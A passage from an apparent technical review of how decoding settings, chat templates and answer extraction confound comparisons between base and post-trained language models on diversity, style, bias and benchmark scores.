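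Extraction errors of this size occur elsewhere. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face reports re-evaluating all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard because the scoring of mathematics answers was broken.

Prompting probably contributed too. Ettinger and colleagues gave the model three solved examples, which show what form the answer should take and where it should end. If Karouzos and colleagues gave the model none, that could help explain why they also measured a lower MBPP score, 23.9% compared with 43.6%.

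The scores of one RL-Zero model support an explanation based on format. After longer RL training on code, the model solved 66.5% of HumanEval, but its MBPP score was 25.4%, almost the same as the base model's. A large improvement in programming should have raised both scores, so the training more likely taught the model to write or end its HumanEval answers in a way the scorer accepts.

The Olmo 3 report contains a similar anomaly. The base model Granite 3.3 8B scored 0.0 on HumanEval, 48.5 on MBPP and 22.3 on HumanEval problems translated into other programming languages. Since it solved over a fifth of the translated problems, it can presumably solve some of the originals.

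The main cause is therefore most likely extraction, made worse by text after the function, and the prompt is likely a further cause. A researcher with the saved outputs could easily test this by keeping only the first complete function in each and running the tests again. If the score rose to 30 or 40%, most of the apparent gain on HumanEval from post-training would be a gain in format. Such a rise would also change how to interpret the diversity results. Karouzos and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the fall in diversity on HumanEval to the removal of wrong answers, but some of those answers may be correct functions followed by unrelated text.

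### The base model's repetitive stories

In the same study, the base model scored only 0.23 for lexical diversity on stories, compared with about 0.80 for the final tuned models, although its stories differed far more in meaning. Length alone can't explain such a low score, which implies a lot of word-for-word repetition. In ordinary prose, nearly every sequence of four or five tokens occurs only once. These two sequence lengths make up two-fifths of the average, so they should contribute nearly 0.4 to the score, however long the stories are.

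The base model's low lexical score most likely comes from looping within each story, which would still leave the stories different from one another. At the model's recommended settings, temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7, the score rose to 0.36, which is consistent with a higher temperature helping the model escape loops. Poor stopping probably made the repetition worse by letting the loops run longer. The base model's four lowest lexical scores were on the four tasks with the longest average outputs. But the final tuned models scored highly on three of those tasks, so long outputs alone don't produce low scores.

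Copying from the prompt could also explain the low score. If all 16 stories repeated the writing prompt word for word, the score would fall even if none of them looped. Counting repeated sequences within each story separately would distinguish copying from looping. Until someone does this, the low score is weak evidence that the base model has a limited vocabulary.

### Making a base model follow instructions with three rules

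Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested how much of instruction following a few simple changes to a base model's probabilities could produce. They used Llama-2-7B with greedy decoding and left its weights unchanged. At each step, they added a score to every token's logit, based on three rules:

- The end token's score rises steadily as the response gets longer.
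- Every token already used in the response gets a penalty.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change at every step. For example, the rules suppress the left angle bracket, which the model tended to copy from the prompt's markup, and words such as "I" and "We", with which it often began a refusal.

The first rule solves the problem of an end token that greedy decoding never picks. If the end token has a probability of 2%, one other token has the remaining 98%, and the rule adds 0.02 to the end token's logit for each token written, the end token takes the lead after about 195 tokens. (The slope of 0.02 is invented for the example.)

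Another language model compared the responses with those of the same base model fine-tuned on 1,030 instructions and answers, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with them. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed token changes. These drops add up to more than the total gain, so the rules work better together than separately.

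Under greedy decoding, a base model can appear almost unable to follow instructions, partly because it doesn't stop, repeats itself or starts with the wrong word. Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model already links instructions to suitable answers. It gave the answer written for an instruction a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model.

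Learning to end a response is not enough to raise the win rate, though. Fine-tuning on 571 poems raised it to 22.9%, about as much as the rules did, but fine-tuning on 1,000 chess games left it at 2.1%. The examples in both datasets had clear endings, but the chess model answered almost every instruction with chess moves.

The rule-based answers were also of modest quality, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the paper's three examples really good. They chose the rules and their weights by hand, testing them on a separate set of instructions. The rules change only decoding, but they contain information about what an assistant's answer should look like, which is part of what fine-tuning teaches. The 22-point gain therefore shows how little has to change before a base model starts to follow instructions, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do under neutral decoding.

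## Comparing diversity

When a base model and its tuned version each write 16 stories from the same prompt, the tuned model's stories are usually more alike. Temperature, prompt format and the treatment of broken text all change the size of this gap in diversity. Much of the gap remains under the controls researchers have tried, although none of the studies below varied the temperature of both models on open-ended text.

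### How much diversity the Olmo 3 models lose

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each of their 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, usually for 500 prompts on each of 15 tasks. The tasks include summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the written-out reasoning.

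Their main measure relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For $K$ outputs with vectors $e_i$, semantic diversity is the average distance between pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The diversity score is 0 when all the outputs mean the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Its average over the tasks was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

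| Training line | SFT | DPO | RL | Base diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The loss of diversity varies by task. On questions about contested values, both final models kept only 22% of the base model's diversity, while the Think model kept 62% on geometry problems.

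The size of the loss also depends on the measure. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. It fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on average, and from 6.9 to 2.6 on stories. Because it uses the same embeddings, it does not independently confirm the loss. Another measure uses a classifier to judge, sentence by sentence, whether two outputs imply or contradict each other. On the 12 tasks outside programming, that score fell by only 9% in the final Think model and 16% in the final Instruct model. So the 38% and 34% figures describe similarity of meaning as one embedding model represents it, and they don't apply to every kind of variety.

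The −38 for Instruct SFT is measured from the base model, but that stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can therefore restore diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because two models wrote the Think demonstrations, while the Instruct ones came from a wider set of sources. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in content and in whether the answers include reasoning, and no experiment varied only the number of sources.

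DPO reduced diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line but by only 4 in the Think line, which had little diversity left before DPO. How much diversity a stage removes therefore depends on the earlier stages.

Comparisons of diversity need models with known training histories, as an early dispute about mode collapse shows. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher writing as janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time to open questions such as "Are bugs real?" The post attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but OpenAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated samples. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also misidentified models, so the exchange could not establish which training method was responsible.

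The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is weak evidence that RL alone can produce a good model with little loss of diversity, because they had changed little in other ways. They solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca's general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost 44 to 51% of the base model's diversity.

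### What the settings check can rule out

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Its semantic diversity was 0.368 at those settings and 0.323 at the settings they used for all models, an average drop of 11% per task. They compare this with the 62% drop at Think SFT and conclude that the temperature difference does not explain the diversity gaps.

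The check changed two settings with opposite effects. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 narrows the output, but raising top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 lets more tokens through. The flat distribution from the earlier examples has probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At the recommended settings, top-p keeps two of these tokens, which leaves 2.0 effective options. At the matched settings, it keeps three, which leaves 2.7, so the matched settings are looser for this distribution despite their lower temperature.

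The results for single tasks are consistent with this. Moving to the matched settings cut the base model's diversity by 32% on MBPP but raised it by 10% on one set of news summaries. The 11% is therefore the net result of two changes, not an estimate of the effect of temperature.

The check also kept the tuned models at a single setting. It shows that running the base model at its recommended settings would slightly widen the gap, leaving the final Instruct model with roughly 30% of the base model's diversity instead of 34%. The more serious worry is that a temperature of 0.6 makes the tuned models' outputs look too similar, as in the earlier example of a peaked distribution. Settings could explain the whole Olmo 3 gap only if a higher temperature roughly tripled the tuned models' diversity, and these data can't show whether it would.

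### Does a higher temperature restore diversity?

A diversity gap still appears in comparisons at temperature 1.0. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared five base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their tuned versions, using top-p 0.95. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts. To make sure the base models wrote stories, the researchers began each story with the first 20 tokens of a different human story.

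All five tuned models were less diverse than their base models, in both wording and meaning, on every measure computed prompt by prompt. This held even when the tuned models received the same plain text prompt as the base models. So the gap can appear without a low temperature or a chat template. The 50 different openings add variety to every model's stories, which probably narrows the gap.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured each training stage in two OLMo families. The share of human stories covered by the models' output fell much more with DPO than with SFT, and changed little with a final RL stage. In the Olmo 3 Think line, by contrast, SFT caused most of the loss, which adds to the disagreement among earlier results about the two stages.

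A more direct test is to raise a tuned model's temperature until its output is as uncertain as the base model's. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, did this when asking models for a random integer from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 valid answers each from Llama-3.1 and four tuned versions of it. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base model's.

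West and Potts then tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for the 8-billion-parameter models. For each tuned model, they used the lowest temperature at which next-token entropy was at least as high as in the base model. All four tuned models were still further from uniform than the base model. West and Potts explain that the extra entropy went largely to tokens outside the valid answers.

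Matching two models on total entropy doesn't ensure that they choose equally evenly among valid answers. Suppose a tuned model choosing among 11 integers gives 7 a probability of 90%, splits 9% equally among the other ten, and spreads the last 1% evenly over 10,000 tokens that are not valid answers. At temperature 2, the invalid tokens take 84% of the probability, and 7 still makes up half of the valid answers. The entropy is 8.5 nats, compared with 2.4 nats for a perfectly even choice among the 11 integers.

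Truncation could change this result. If the decoder removed the invalid tokens before applying the temperature, a high enough temperature would bring the 11 integers close to uniform. The test shows that a higher temperature alone fails on this task, but not that every decoder would fail. Stories are harder to diversify this way, because a few words may decide the plot while the temperature affects the choice of every word.

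Measured diversity also depends on whether a model gives its answers in one response or in separate ones. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one response, three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats. The most common number of repeats was three in truly random sequences and in the base models' sequences, but zero in the tuned models'. A tuned model can thus spread its choices within one response and still give nearly the same answer in separate ones.

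Changing the weights offers another way to separate training from decoding. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B further on 18 million tokens of creative writing. They then added back a share $s$ of the difference that Meta's post-training had made to the original weights:

$$\theta = \hat\theta_{\text{base}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

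Here $\hat\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the weights after the training on creative writing. As $s$ rose from 0 to 1, the stories followed their prompts better and more of them reached an ending, but they became less diverse. Only the amount of post-training in the weights changed, so this is good evidence that much of the loss of diversity comes from the weights themselves.

The researchers then applied RL to the version with $s = 0.6$, with rewards for quality and for variety in genre, tone, style and names. The average distance between stories written for the same prompt rose from 0.125 in the original tuned model to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human stories. Their scale halves the cosine distance, so these numbers are not comparable with the Olmo 3 ones. The share of complete stories also rose, from 73% to 98.5%. Post-training can therefore avoid low diversity, at least for short stories.

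### The chat template as a second confound

Researchers usually give a tuned model its chat template and a base model plain text. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) isolated the template's effect by giving five tuned models the same instructions with and without it, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Output was more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When the models completed short everyday stories, semantic diversity was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high without the template, depending on the model.

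The special tokens explain only part of the drop in diversity. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless tokens, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", diversity rose a little but stayed well below its level with the bare instruction. The layout of a conversation seems to be enough to trigger the tuned model's usual way of answering. The template also lowered the entropy of the next token, most clearly early in the response.

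Raising the temperature increased diversity with and without the template, but much less with it. A temperature sweep that uses the chat template can therefore overstate how much a tuned model's weights limit the effect of temperature. Asking for creativity while keeping the template increased diversity on some tasks, but not much on stories. In one model, the request raised semantic diversity on the everyday stories from 0.199 to 0.226, while removing the template raised it to 0.377.

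Some of the variety gained by dropping the template may come from answers that don't address the task. To examine this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same instructions in different formats. The table compares a model trained with a template, run both with and without it, to a model trained without one. The first five rows give semantic diversity and the last two give test scores. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a length limit.

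| Task | Template in training and use | Template in training only | No template in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.425 | 0.551 | 0.526 |
| Everyday stories (ROCStory) | 0.365 | 0.474 | 0.398 |
| Story endings (Story Cloze) | 0.377 | 0.456 | 0.391 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 0.499 | 0.667 | 0.716 |
| IFEval | 31% | 16% | 31% |
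| GSM8K | 39% | 24% | 44% |

Removing the template from a model trained with it cut the IFEval score to 16%, slightly below the base model's 18%, so some of the extra diversity probably came from a failure to follow instructions. The model trained without a template is a fairer comparison because it follows instructions as well as the first model does with its template. It kept most of the added diversity on writing prompts and gained even more on the two question sets, but it kept less than a third of the gain on the other two story tasks. The template therefore does reduce diversity, but on some tasks the effect is smaller than the simple comparison suggests.

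The template's effect also looks too small to explain the Olmo 3 gap on stories. On the same kind of writing prompts, dropping the template raised diversity by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the five models that Yun and colleagues tested. A factor of 1.4 would raise the final Olmo 3 models from 0.20 to 0.28, about half of the base model's 0.54. The estimate is rough because the models and embeddings differ.

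Format can matter in reasoning models too. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think models' reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, and this made summaries more diverse. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on two sets of news summaries it rose by factors of 1.8 and 2.4. Quality fell at the same time. On the Reddit posts, the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to a human-written reference dropped from 38% to 12.5%. On most other tasks, suppressing the reasoning changed diversity little, so the paper's conclusion that it never restored diversity holds outside summarisation but not for summaries.

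### Diversity among good outputs

A base model can look diverse because it makes many different mistakes. If half of its answers to a math problem are wrong in different ways, training that removes those errors will lower measured diversity without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both among all outputs and among only the correct ones, on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows results for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

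| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct | Share of the fall found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
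| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On every task except HumanEval, most of the fall in diversity remains after removing wrong answers. The remaining shares are similar for the final Think model, at 65 to 95% on those five tasks. (The paper's text gives 38% for MBPP, but this looks like the share due to removed errors.) The HumanEval row is the least reliable because the base model's scores there probably reflect faulty answer extraction.

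The correct-only figures also have a selection problem, because each model's average includes only the prompts it answered correctly at least twice. The weaker base model's average therefore leaves out more of the hard problems. If easy problems allow fewer distinct solutions, the table understates how much diversity the tuned model has lost. Comparing the models only on prompts that both answered correctly at least twice would remove this bias.

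For code, Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much correct programs differed in structure, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common. They contrast the Think model's 0.53 on HumanEval with values around 0.89 for less-tuned models on MBPP, but these are different tasks. On HumanEval, the base and Instruct models both scored 0.59 and the Think model scored 0.53, so variety barely fell. On MBPP, variety clearly fell, from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 and 0.59 for the final models.

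Whether tuned models count as less diverse also depends on how a measure treats bad outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the diversity and quality of LLM generated content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) as showing that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among high-quality outputs. A quality-adjusted score can rise simply because a model produces more good outputs, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the table.

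Suppose a score counts the distance between two answers only if both are correct, and counts every other pair as zero. If all GSM8K questions were equally hard, the expected score would be the squared accuracy times the diversity among correct answers. That gives $0.52^2 \times 0.135 = 0.037$ for the base model and $0.80^2 \times 0.074 = 0.047$ for the Instruct model. The Instruct model scores higher, although its correct answers are more alike. Real questions differ in difficulty, which could reduce or reverse this lead. Someone who samples a fixed number of answers and wants several good, different ones may prefer this score, but it doesn't measure whether training narrowed the range of good answers.

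The base model's variety can be useful even when it includes errors. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, while the final Think model gained 0.4 points. The gap between them shrank from 37 points to 13. Voting counts only the final numbers, however varied the solutions are, and it helps when the correct number is more common than any single wrong one. Scattered errors are therefore a likelier explanation than the one Karouzos and colleagues give for such gains, which is diversity among correct answers.

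Stories have no correct answers to filter by, so the objection is harder to test on them. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, a judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the base model's high diversity on stories may come from texts that few readers would want.

Broken text can score high on embedding distance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also tested a variant of DPO designed to increase diversity. Its stories had the highest average distance of any model in the study, 0.236, but only 1.7% were complete. Human raters gave its sets of stories 2.95 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 3.87 for the RL-trained model, whose average distance was slightly lower at 0.226. The raters may have given lower diversity scores to stories because they were bad, but the embedding measure clearly did not capture something that mattered to them.

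A small poetry contest suggests that a base model's variety is not all noise. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by Llama-3.1-70B and two tuned versions, with five poems per model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on each topic, but never the one judged most pleasant. People preferred a base-model poem overall on one topic, but the median base-model poem ranked about tenth of 15. Measuring the average distance between outputs would not distinguish the base model's most original poems from the many that people liked less.

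## Comparing style and behavioural tendencies

Researchers measure style and behaviour as rates, such as how often a model uses a certain construction, refuses a request or picks a particular opinion. Decoding settings change these rates and can make two models look more different or more alike than their probabilities are.

### How a setting changes a rate

Suppose a model has to choose between "however" and "but", and picks "however" with probability $p$ at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature multiplies the log-odds of that choice:

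$$\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that picks "however" 60% of the time at $T = 1$ picks it 69% of the time at $T = 0.5$ and every time under greedy decoding. The table compares it with two other models.

| Setting | Model A | Model B | Model C | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 60% | 97% | 20 points | 37 points |
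| T = 0.7 | 36% | 64% | 99.3% | 28 points | 35 points |
| T = 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 99.9% | 38 points | 31 points |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |

Greedy decoding makes A and B look like opposites, although their preferences are fairly similar. It also produces identical outputs from B and C, whose preferences differ more. If B is a base model and C is its tuned version, a greedy comparison would show none of the effect of training on this choice.

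The overall rate of a behaviour doesn't determine how that rate will change with temperature. Suppose that at $T = 1$, one model has a 60% chance of refusing each of 100 prompts, while another always refuses 60 of them and never refuses the other 40. Both have an overall refusal rate of 60%, but under greedy decoding the first refuses all 100 prompts and the second still refuses 60.

Temperature can reverse which behaviour is more common, because the probability of one behaviour can be split across many first words. If a model has five ways to begin a refusal, each with a probability of 12%, and begins every helpful answer with "Sure" (40%), it refuses 60% of the time at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the refusal rate falls to 31%, and under greedy decoding it is zero.

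The measured rate of a real preference can vary widely with temperature. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random digit, always chose 7 at temperature 0 and chose it about 40% of the time at 1.5. If the other nine digits were equally likely, the share of 7s at temperature 1.0 would be 62%.

### Gender bias that resembles a lower temperature

In an early paper from Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that RLHF changed a gender-bias score much as a lower temperature would. They gave every model the same request to complete a sentence of the form "For work, the lady is a", using 12 pairs of gendered terms such as "lady" and "gentleman". They then computed the probability of each of 76 occupations, without sampling. The score for an occupation $O$ is

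$$B_O = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\frac{P(O \mid \text{female term})}{P(O \mid \text{male term})},$$

and a model's overall score is the average size of $B_O$, ignoring its sign.

The RLHF models had higher bias scores than the context-distilled models they were trained from. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt, here one describing a helpful assistant, always came first. The comparison therefore covers only the RLHF stage, not the earlier change from the base model. When Bai and colleagues evaluated the context-distilled models at a temperature of about 0.6, the models' bias scores were very close to those of the RLHF models.

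A lower temperature raises the score because differences between log-probabilities grow by a factor of about $1/T$. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 2% after "woman" and 0.5% after "man", a ratio of 4 to 1. At $T = 0.6$ the ratio becomes about 10 to 1. (The scaling is only approximate, since each set of probabilities also has to be rescaled to sum to 1, and the two rescalings can differ.)

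Models with matching average scores could still have different biases, for example if RLHF had weakened the association between women and nursing but strengthened others. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores for all 76 occupations and found a very strong correlation between the RLHF and context-distilled models. On this test, RLHF mostly amplified associations the model already had. The bias scores also grew with model size, which Bai and colleagues attribute to longer RLHF training in the larger models, not to size itself.

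The result doesn't mean that the higher bias is an artefact of decoding, because Bai and colleagues computed the RLHF models' scores directly from their probabilities. People who sample from these models at temperature 1 will therefore get the stronger associations. The test covers only a small part of the distribution, since the larger models assigned the 76 occupations a combined 2 to 8% of their probability.

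RLHF changed other behaviour in ways that a temperature of 0.6 probably can't reproduce. In an earlier version of the test, the models completed sentences such as "The CEO was a", and the RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than the others to use a gendered term. For a temperature of 0.6 to make a word ten times rarer, the word must start at least 30 times less probable than the top candidate. That seems unlikely for "man", though it may be true of "bride". The RLHF models also wrote much more positively about all the racial and religious groups tested, which looks more like a change in which outputs are most probable than a sharpening of the original distribution.

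Some bias measures rise when a model becomes more certain. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), compares the probabilities of two versions of a sentence, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that uses "she", and treats lower entropy in that choice as more bias. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 97–3 split has 0.19 bits. Setting $T = 0.5$ lowers the entropy of the 60–40 split to 0.89 bits. Training that sharpened every preference equally would therefore make a model look more biased on this measure, even if it left the direction of every preference unchanged.

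### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared the writing of two Llama 3 base models, their tuned versions and two GPT-4o models with human text. Each model received about 500 words from a human text and wrote the next 500. The study then compared how often the model's text and the human continuation used 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe styles, such as passives, hedges and types of clause.

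The tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") at 1.5 to 2 times. The Llama base models stayed closer to human rates on both. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. The GPT-4o models used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did. Some differences from human writing didn't depend on tuning. All four Llama models joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, while both GPT-4o models avoided this.

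Base models' text can still be distinguished from human text. A random forest, a classifier that can use combinations of features, typically told human text from any one model's text with 93 to 98% accuracy. A simpler classifier that only adds up the features did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75% on the base ones. This suggests that base models use individual features at close to human rates but combine them differently than people do.

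Reinhart and colleagues used one setting per model, so their study can't show how the gap between base and tuned models would change at other settings. Their methods section doesn't give a temperature for the Llama models, which they ran with vLLM, a program that by default samples at temperature 1.0 without truncation. Broken output also affected some of the word rates. Llama-3-8B used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated it 308 times, and the tuned Llama models overused "continuation" because some of their replies began by announcing one.

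Sharpening the base model's preferences would not easily make a rare construction more common, so it may not fully explain the tuned models' style. Suppose a base model ends 10% of its sentences with a participial clause at $T = 1$, and every sentence offers the same choice. At $T = 0.5$, the rate falls to 1.2%. Raising it to 30% would take a temperature of about 2.6, which flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. In real text, some contexts make a participial clause the most likely option, and a lower temperature would make it more common there. Still, if a tuned model's rate is several times higher than the base model's, a change in preferences is the likelier explanation. Researchers could check by running the base model at a few temperatures and counting the same features.

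Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had 16 models continue British English texts, mostly at temperatures 0 and 1, and scored the results on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or persuasive a text is. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human originals overall. They found no systematic effect of temperature, since each model's outputs at the two settings usually had similar profiles.

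One exception was GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode, where it continues a text without a chat format. At temperature 1 its style was very close to the originals, but at temperature 0 it ranked second to last of all the models and settings. It behaves somewhat like a base model in this mode, but it had been through RLHF, so the result is only suggestive for base models. Most of the other models were ordinary chat models, whose output distributions are peaked, so temperature has little effect on them. The general finding is therefore weak evidence of how base models respond to temperature.

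In a parallel test on Czech texts, some models repeated a single sentence or paragraph indefinitely at temperature 0. Milička and colleagues left these models out at that setting, which removed the cases where temperature mattered most. The prompt also affected style strongly. When GPT-3.5-turbo was given ChatGPT's long system prompt, its English output was closer in style to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own output with a short prompt.

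*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared stories written at temperature 0.6 by the base and tuned versions of six models with around 7 billion parameters. The tuned versions used a wider vocabulary but a narrower range of sentence structures and meanings. Part of the vocabulary gap may come from base models looping at this fairly low temperature, as the Olmo 3 base model probably did. In OLMo, however, vocabulary barely changed with SFT and increased with DPO, which fits that explanation less well.

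They also varied the temperature and found that the models mostly kept their ranking, so they recommend testing at one fixed temperature. This is reasonable advice for comparing tuned models. But between a base model and its tuned version, the size of the gap could change a lot even if the ranking stayed the same, and researchers usually want to attribute the size of the gap to training.

Comparing different generations of models adds further confounds. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer tuned models than in older base models. The vocabulary result conflicts with Guo, Shang and Clavel's finding that tuned models use a wider vocabulary, but the older and newer models also differ in pretraining data and size.

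### Detectability in the RAID corpus

Another measure of style is the share of a model's texts that detectors recognise as machine-written. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a collection of more than 6 million machine-written texts in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. They used both greedy decoding and plain sampling at temperature 1. For open models, they also ran each method with a repetition penalty of 1.2, making four settings.

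The table shows results for RAID's three pairs of non-chat and chat models, averaged over the settings. Self-BLEU measures how much texts overlap in wording, and human texts scored 7.6. The other columns give the share of texts that two detectors caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts.

| Pair | Self-BLEU: non-chat / chat | Binoculars: non-chat / chat | GPTZero: non-chat / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
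| Mistral 7B | 19.1 / 9.2 | 62.3% / 91.7% | 28.9% / 95.6% |
| MPT 30B | 22.1 / 5.4 | 45.2% / 70.8% | 24.8% / 85.9% |
| Cohere | 11.0 / 11.0 | 94.8% / 95.4% | 43.9% / 74.6% |

Across all 12 detectors, the chat model was easier to detect in 33 of 36 comparisons. This agrees with Reinhart and colleagues' finding that tuning moves a model's style away from human writing. However, the chat models were prompted with an instruction such as "Write the abstract", while the non-chat models were given an opening line for the abstract to follow.

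The Mistral and MPT base models look more repetitive than their chat versions on Self-BLEU, although base models usually write more varied text under sampling. Half of the texts were generated with greedy decoding, which makes base models loop. Dugan and colleagues found that both sampling and the repetition penalty greatly reduced repetition, so the average Self-BLEU over the four settings depends on how many of them are greedy.

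Decoding settings also affected detectors of machine-generated text, which did substantially better on greedy text than on sampled text. Adding a repetition penalty lowered their accuracy by up to 38 points. *RepreGuard* (2025), which introduces a new detector, split RAID's results by model type and decoding. Most existing detectors worked well without the penalty, but with the penalty and sampling, their performance fell close to chance on non-chat models, a bigger drop than on chat models.

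The difference in detectability between base and chat models therefore depends strongly on the penalty. A likely reason is that a penalty changes the choice of word more easily in a flat distribution, as in the earlier examples. The Cohere models, which don't offer this kind of penalty, are a partial check. Binoculars found almost no gap between them, but GPTZero found one of 31 points, so the penalty can't account for every difference. (The two Cohere models may also be more alike in their training than the other pairs.)

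### Opinions and refusals

Opinion surveys offer fixed answers, so a researcher can read the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" directly, without choosing a temperature. This works only if the model answers with a letter straight away. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the answer that six tuned models wrote under greedy decoding, using 414 survey questions about public issues. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two disagreed in up to 66% of cases, often because the model wrote a refusal.

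When the prompt included an example of the answer format that ended in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-Chat's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, though its written answers were spread more evenly. Base models usually get such examples, so researchers could mistake a copied letter for an opinion. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, but their results show that avoiding sampling doesn't by itself make opinion measurements comparable.

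Some researchers set the temperature to 0 after a trial shows that temperature matters little. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) did this when asking models to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely a claim was to harm certain groups. Its trial found no significant change across temperatures in the ratings or their variability within a model. This is a good reason to use temperature 0 for those models, but researchers comparing them with a base model would need to include that model in the trial, since greedy decoding would hide any spread in its ratings.

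### Telling sharper preferences from reordered ones

Temperature never changes the order of a model's token probabilities, so a researcher can test whether a difference between two models could come from sharpness alone. The researcher needs both models' probabilities for many small choices, measured at $T = 1$ with the same preceding text. The table gives three invented examples, each a choice between two tokens.

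| Choice | Base, T = 1 | Base, T = 0.5 | Tuned, T = 1 | Could a lower temperature explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't" over "do not" | 70% | 84% | 85% | Yes |
| "but" over "however" | 60% | 69% | 35% | No |
| A list marker over plain text | 5% | 0.3% | 80% | No |

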